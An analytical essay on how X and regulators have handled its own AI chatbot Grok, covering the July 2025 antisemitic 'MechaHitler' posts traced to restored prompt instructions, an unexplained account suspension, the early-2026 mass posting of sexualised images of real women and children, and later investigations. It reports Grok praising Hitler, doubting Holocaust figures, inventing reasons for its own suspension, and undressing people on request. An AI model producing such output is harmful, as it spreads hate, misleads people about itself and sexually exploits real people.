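Twitch had little to lose when it suspended Neuro-sama, because most of the lost income was Vedal's. X is in a different position with Grok, an AI chatbot that answers users publicly from its own X account. Grok's maker, xAI, bought X in March 2025 and now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. xAI has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, as Rankin reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). Companies under one owner therefore write X's rules, decide whether Grok's posts break them, and run Grok's account.

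This conflict of interest weakens deterrence. In the earlier model of an operator's choice, the platform set the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. With Grok, the group that pays for the safeguards also controls both, and it would lose traffic if it suspended the account. It also holds the logs, so outsiders mostly learn what it chooses to publish. Anyone who wants to run a competing AI reply bot on X needs written approval from a company that shares an owner with Grok.

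None of this proves that X treats Grok leniently. Advertisers, regulators and bad publicity all give the owner reasons to keep it under control.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, a user asked Grok which 20th-century figure would best deal with a supposed outbreak of hatred against white people. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". Grok also made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". That evening, the Grok account announced that xAI was removing the posts and had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts*, 2025). Dataconomy (2025) reported that xAI froze the account that Tuesday and restored it on Saturday. Users could still talk to Grok privately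 during the freeze.

xAI then published an unusually detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI said it had found these lines by experimenting with the instructions, and that they made Grok echo extremist posts in the same thread. It removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives.

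This is far more informative than anything the operators of the two suspended Twitch channels published, but it leaves questions open. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI said it had noticed the bad replies that morning, so it left Grok posting for at least three more hours. Czopek also reports that xAI had added a new instruction over the preceding holiday weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", but xAI blamed only the old lines. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget reports that some of the replies came without such prompting.

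X's April 2026 automation rules prohibit outside operators from automating activity that promotes violence or hateful conduct. X can suspend accounts that break this rule but doesn't have to, so an outside bot might also have been offline for only four days. But its operator would have had to satisfy X before the bot could return, whereas xAI itself decided how long Grok stayed offline and whether the repair was good enough.

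### The suspension nobody explained

On 11 August 2025, X briefly suspended the Grok account. Neither X nor xAI gave an official reason. *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), by the news agency AFP, lists explanations that Grok generated when users asked, including technical bugs, wrong answers that users had flagged, and a hateful conduct violation for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok didn't know why it had happened.

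Musk was probably right that Grok had no information about why its account was suspended. A language model has no access to a platform's enforcement records unless someone provides it, but it will produce a plausible reason when asked for one. Grok's replies are therefore poor evidence for the Gaza explanation, even though The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) and other news reports quoted them prominently. Musk's explanation is more credible, but he didn't say what the error was. An automated system might have flagged Grok's posts as it would anyone's, or an employee might have suspended the account by mistake.

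An outside operator who lost an account by mistake would normally have to appeal. In the EU, X would also owe that operator a statement of reasons. xAI may have received one privately, but the public can't tell whether X corrected a mistake or excused a violation. When the Grok account returned, it posted "I'm back and more based than ever!", which expressed no remorse. "Based" is slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions.

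### The sexualised images of early 2026

In December 2025, xAI made Grok's image tools available to all users. People could reply to a woman's photograph on X and ask Grok to undress her, and the Grok account would post the result publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

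Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked some by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children, and estimated about three million. In a random sample of 20,000 images, it found 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone could make that figure about a fifth too high or too low. CCDH's definition also included swimwear, so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

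On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, though Virginia's attorney general later argued that it "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that X also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

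The Washington Times (2026) noted reports the next day that the block on editing wasn't working yet. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also didn't cover Grok's own app and website. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

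X mainly blamed the people typing the requests. Its safety team warned that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Those users did deserve blame, since they requested the images. But X's rules hold outside operators responsible for their bots, and according to Kapoor, prompts as simple as "remove her clothes" were enough to get these images from Grok.

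Neither Conger and colleagues nor Kapoor mentions any suspension of the Grok account over the images. X can permanently suspend an outside developer's account just for using a script to operate its website, even if every post is harmless.

### Investigations without a verdict

Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same a day later. These blocks were the closest thing to a suspension that anyone outside the company imposed. Investigations elsewhere have moved slowly.

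In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened a case against X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, with no findings on the images. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could reach pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed that, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block the site.

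The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists two main issues: whether X properly assessed and reduced Grok's risks, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before launching the new functions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated the case as undecided on 3 December. That day, the Commission published preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in a case it had opened in April 2024. If the Grok case takes as long, its preliminary findings will arrive in late 2028.

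French police searched X's Paris office in February in a criminal investigation that covers Holocaust denial by Grok as well as the images. Musk didn't appear for questioning in April. In May, the Paris prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, X and xAI under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In late August, a prosecutor on the case was still publicly calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

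In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November under state consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and the return of any profits. The company told the Associated Press that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse Grok and that it had promptly tightened its protections. Minnesota has banned services that let users create nude images of real people, with fines of $500,000. xAI is challenging the law, but a judge refused to suspend it in the meantime (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026).

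By early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have fined X or xAI over the images.

### Meta deletes its own AI profiles

Meta handled a smaller case very differently. In September 2023 it launched 28 AI characters with profiles on Instagram and Facebook. It later dropped most of them, but a few stayed online, including "Liv", presented as a Black queer mother of two. At the end of 2024, a Meta executive told the Financial Times that he expected AI characters to exist on the platforms much as ordinary accounts do. Users then sought out the old profiles and mocked them. The Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah published a conversation in which Liv claimed that its creators included no Black people.

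Meta deleted the profiles within days, in early January 2025. Its spokesperson Liz Sweeney told CNN that they came from an early experiment, that humans had managed them, and that a bug had stopped people from blocking them. Meta did not say the profiles had broken a rule. The bug was a real problem because blocking is the one sanction users can impose without the platform's help. But fixing it didn't obviously require deleting the profiles, so the bad publicity probably contributed to the decision.

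Meta showed that a platform can remove its own AI accounts quickly, but the decision was easy because the profiles were old and few people liked them. Grok, by contrast, is one of xAI's main products. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but a platform will probably find it easiest to enforce its rules against its own account when that account is worth little to it.

### Does an owner who can repair Grok need to suspend it?

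The best defence of X is that it can get Grok fixed without suspending it. Twitch can't edit Neuro-sama's code, so it suspends the channel and hopes that Vedal will fix the fault. The engineers at X's sister company, xAI, have Grok's complete logs and can change it within hours. Once they have fixed the fault, suspending the account for another two weeks protects nobody. Wikipedia lets faulty bots return on the same principle. xAI more or less followed that principle in July 2025, when it stopped Grok's replies, found a cause, removed it and published an explanation.

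If this worked reliably, serious faults should have become rare. Czopek describes three earlier incidents, two of them only weeks before the Hitler posts.

| When | What Grok did | Explanation given | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Followed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee changed the prompt | xAI reversed the change |
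| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies | An "unauthorized modification" of the prompt | xAI promised to publish its prompts and review changes |
| May 2025 | Expressed doubt about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust | A "programming error", according to Grok | No separate fix reported |
| July 2025 | Praised Hitler | An update restored old instructions | xAI removed the code and restructured the system |
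| December 2025 to January 2026 | Posted sexualised images of real people | Misuse by "bad actors" | X restricted the tool in stages |

In February, May and July 2025, someone changed Grok's instructions or code and nobody stopped the change before it reached the public, so random slips can't explain most of this record. The faults did differ, so each repair may have worked, and the exposure problem also applies to Grok because it answers an enormous number of people. But xAI had promised in May that employees would no longer be able to modify the prompt without review. Less than two months later, an update brought back instructions that xAI itself blamed for the worst posts. Either the new review didn't cover that kind of change, or it failed.

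The image case is harder to defend, because the repairs fell short even of what X had announced. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit material was still on the Grok platform. xAI had also marketed a "spicy mode", so the images weren't a technical accident. Virginia alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", though no court has ruled on that claim. If the claim is true, the owner's ability to repair Grok made no difference, because the owner didn't want to repair it.

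In May 2025, Grok wrote of the Holocaust that it was "skeptical of these figures". The most directly comparable case involving an outside operator is Neuro-sama, whose two-week suspension from Twitch was probably for a similar remark. Czopek mentions no suspension of Grok in May. YouTube would normally have given a channel a warning and two strikes for three violations as close together as Grok's in May and July, one strike short of the number that can end a channel.

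The ability to repair an AI directly is a good reason to keep suspensions short, but not to let the owner decide when one is needed. A pause matters most while the fault is still active. xAI took at least three hours to impose one in July 2025, and in January 2026 it kept the image tool running in public for more than a week.

### What outsiders can do

Regulators can penalise X, which has no incentive to penalise itself. They seem to have had some effect even before any fine. X closed the gap in its age checks when Ofcom raised it, and in May 2026 it made commitments on illegal hate and terrorist content and now reports to Ofcom on them every quarter. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair cited X as a company that "has changed", though he was also defending Ofcom's record.

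Jurisdiction is a serious limit on regulators. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) explains that Ofcom's case excludes xAI, because the law restricts what Ofcom can do about images that a standalone chatbot creates. Ofcom can ask whether X prevented the images from spreading, but not whether xAI should have built the tool differently. A regulator may thus have to treat X and xAI separately, even though they act as one company when running Grok.

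The EU requires a risk report before launch, which deals with the problem earlier. This resembles X's own rule that outside developers must get approval before they run an AI reply bot, except that the report goes to someone outside the company. But the platform writes the report itself, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing which of their services to include.

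Courts can do things that regulators often can't, such as compensate victims. People whose childhood photographs Grok allegedly turned into nude images are suing (Hutchinson, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, 2026). In Britain, the MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok. Such an order would work like a condition of reinstatement that the owner couldn't quietly drop. Virginia's case alleges that X's January statements about its new limits were misleading. If companies are penalized for falsely announcing fixes, honest announcements will be easier to believe. Meanwhile, xAI is trying to hold a user responsible instead, by suing a South Carolina man who allegedly used Grok to make abuse material (Stanciuc, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, 2026).

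An independent audit would check the system without waiting for victims. Digital Policy Alert records that in February and March 2026 Ofcom's researchers planned a version of this, testing X and Grok from accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Such tests can show how Grok behaves but not why. To check a repair, an auditor would also need the kinds of logs that an operator might submit with an appeal, and a list of who approved each update. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, but an auditor who accepted X's own list of relevant services could miss Grok.

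X could also publish an incident report whenever Grok breaks a rule, listing the rule, the posts, how long it took to stop them, the penalty and the name of whoever decided on it. xAI's explanation in July 2025 contained roughly half of this, and X published none of it in August. Outside bodies also keep records, such as the OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation and Antisemitic Content* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, but that entry draws on news articles and can't add what the company hasn't disclosed.

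Journalists and campaigners could count the images from January 2026 only because Grok had posted them publicly. Nobody outside the company can count the images made in Grok's app, because users generate them in private. Even monitoring public posts carries a legal risk, since Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.
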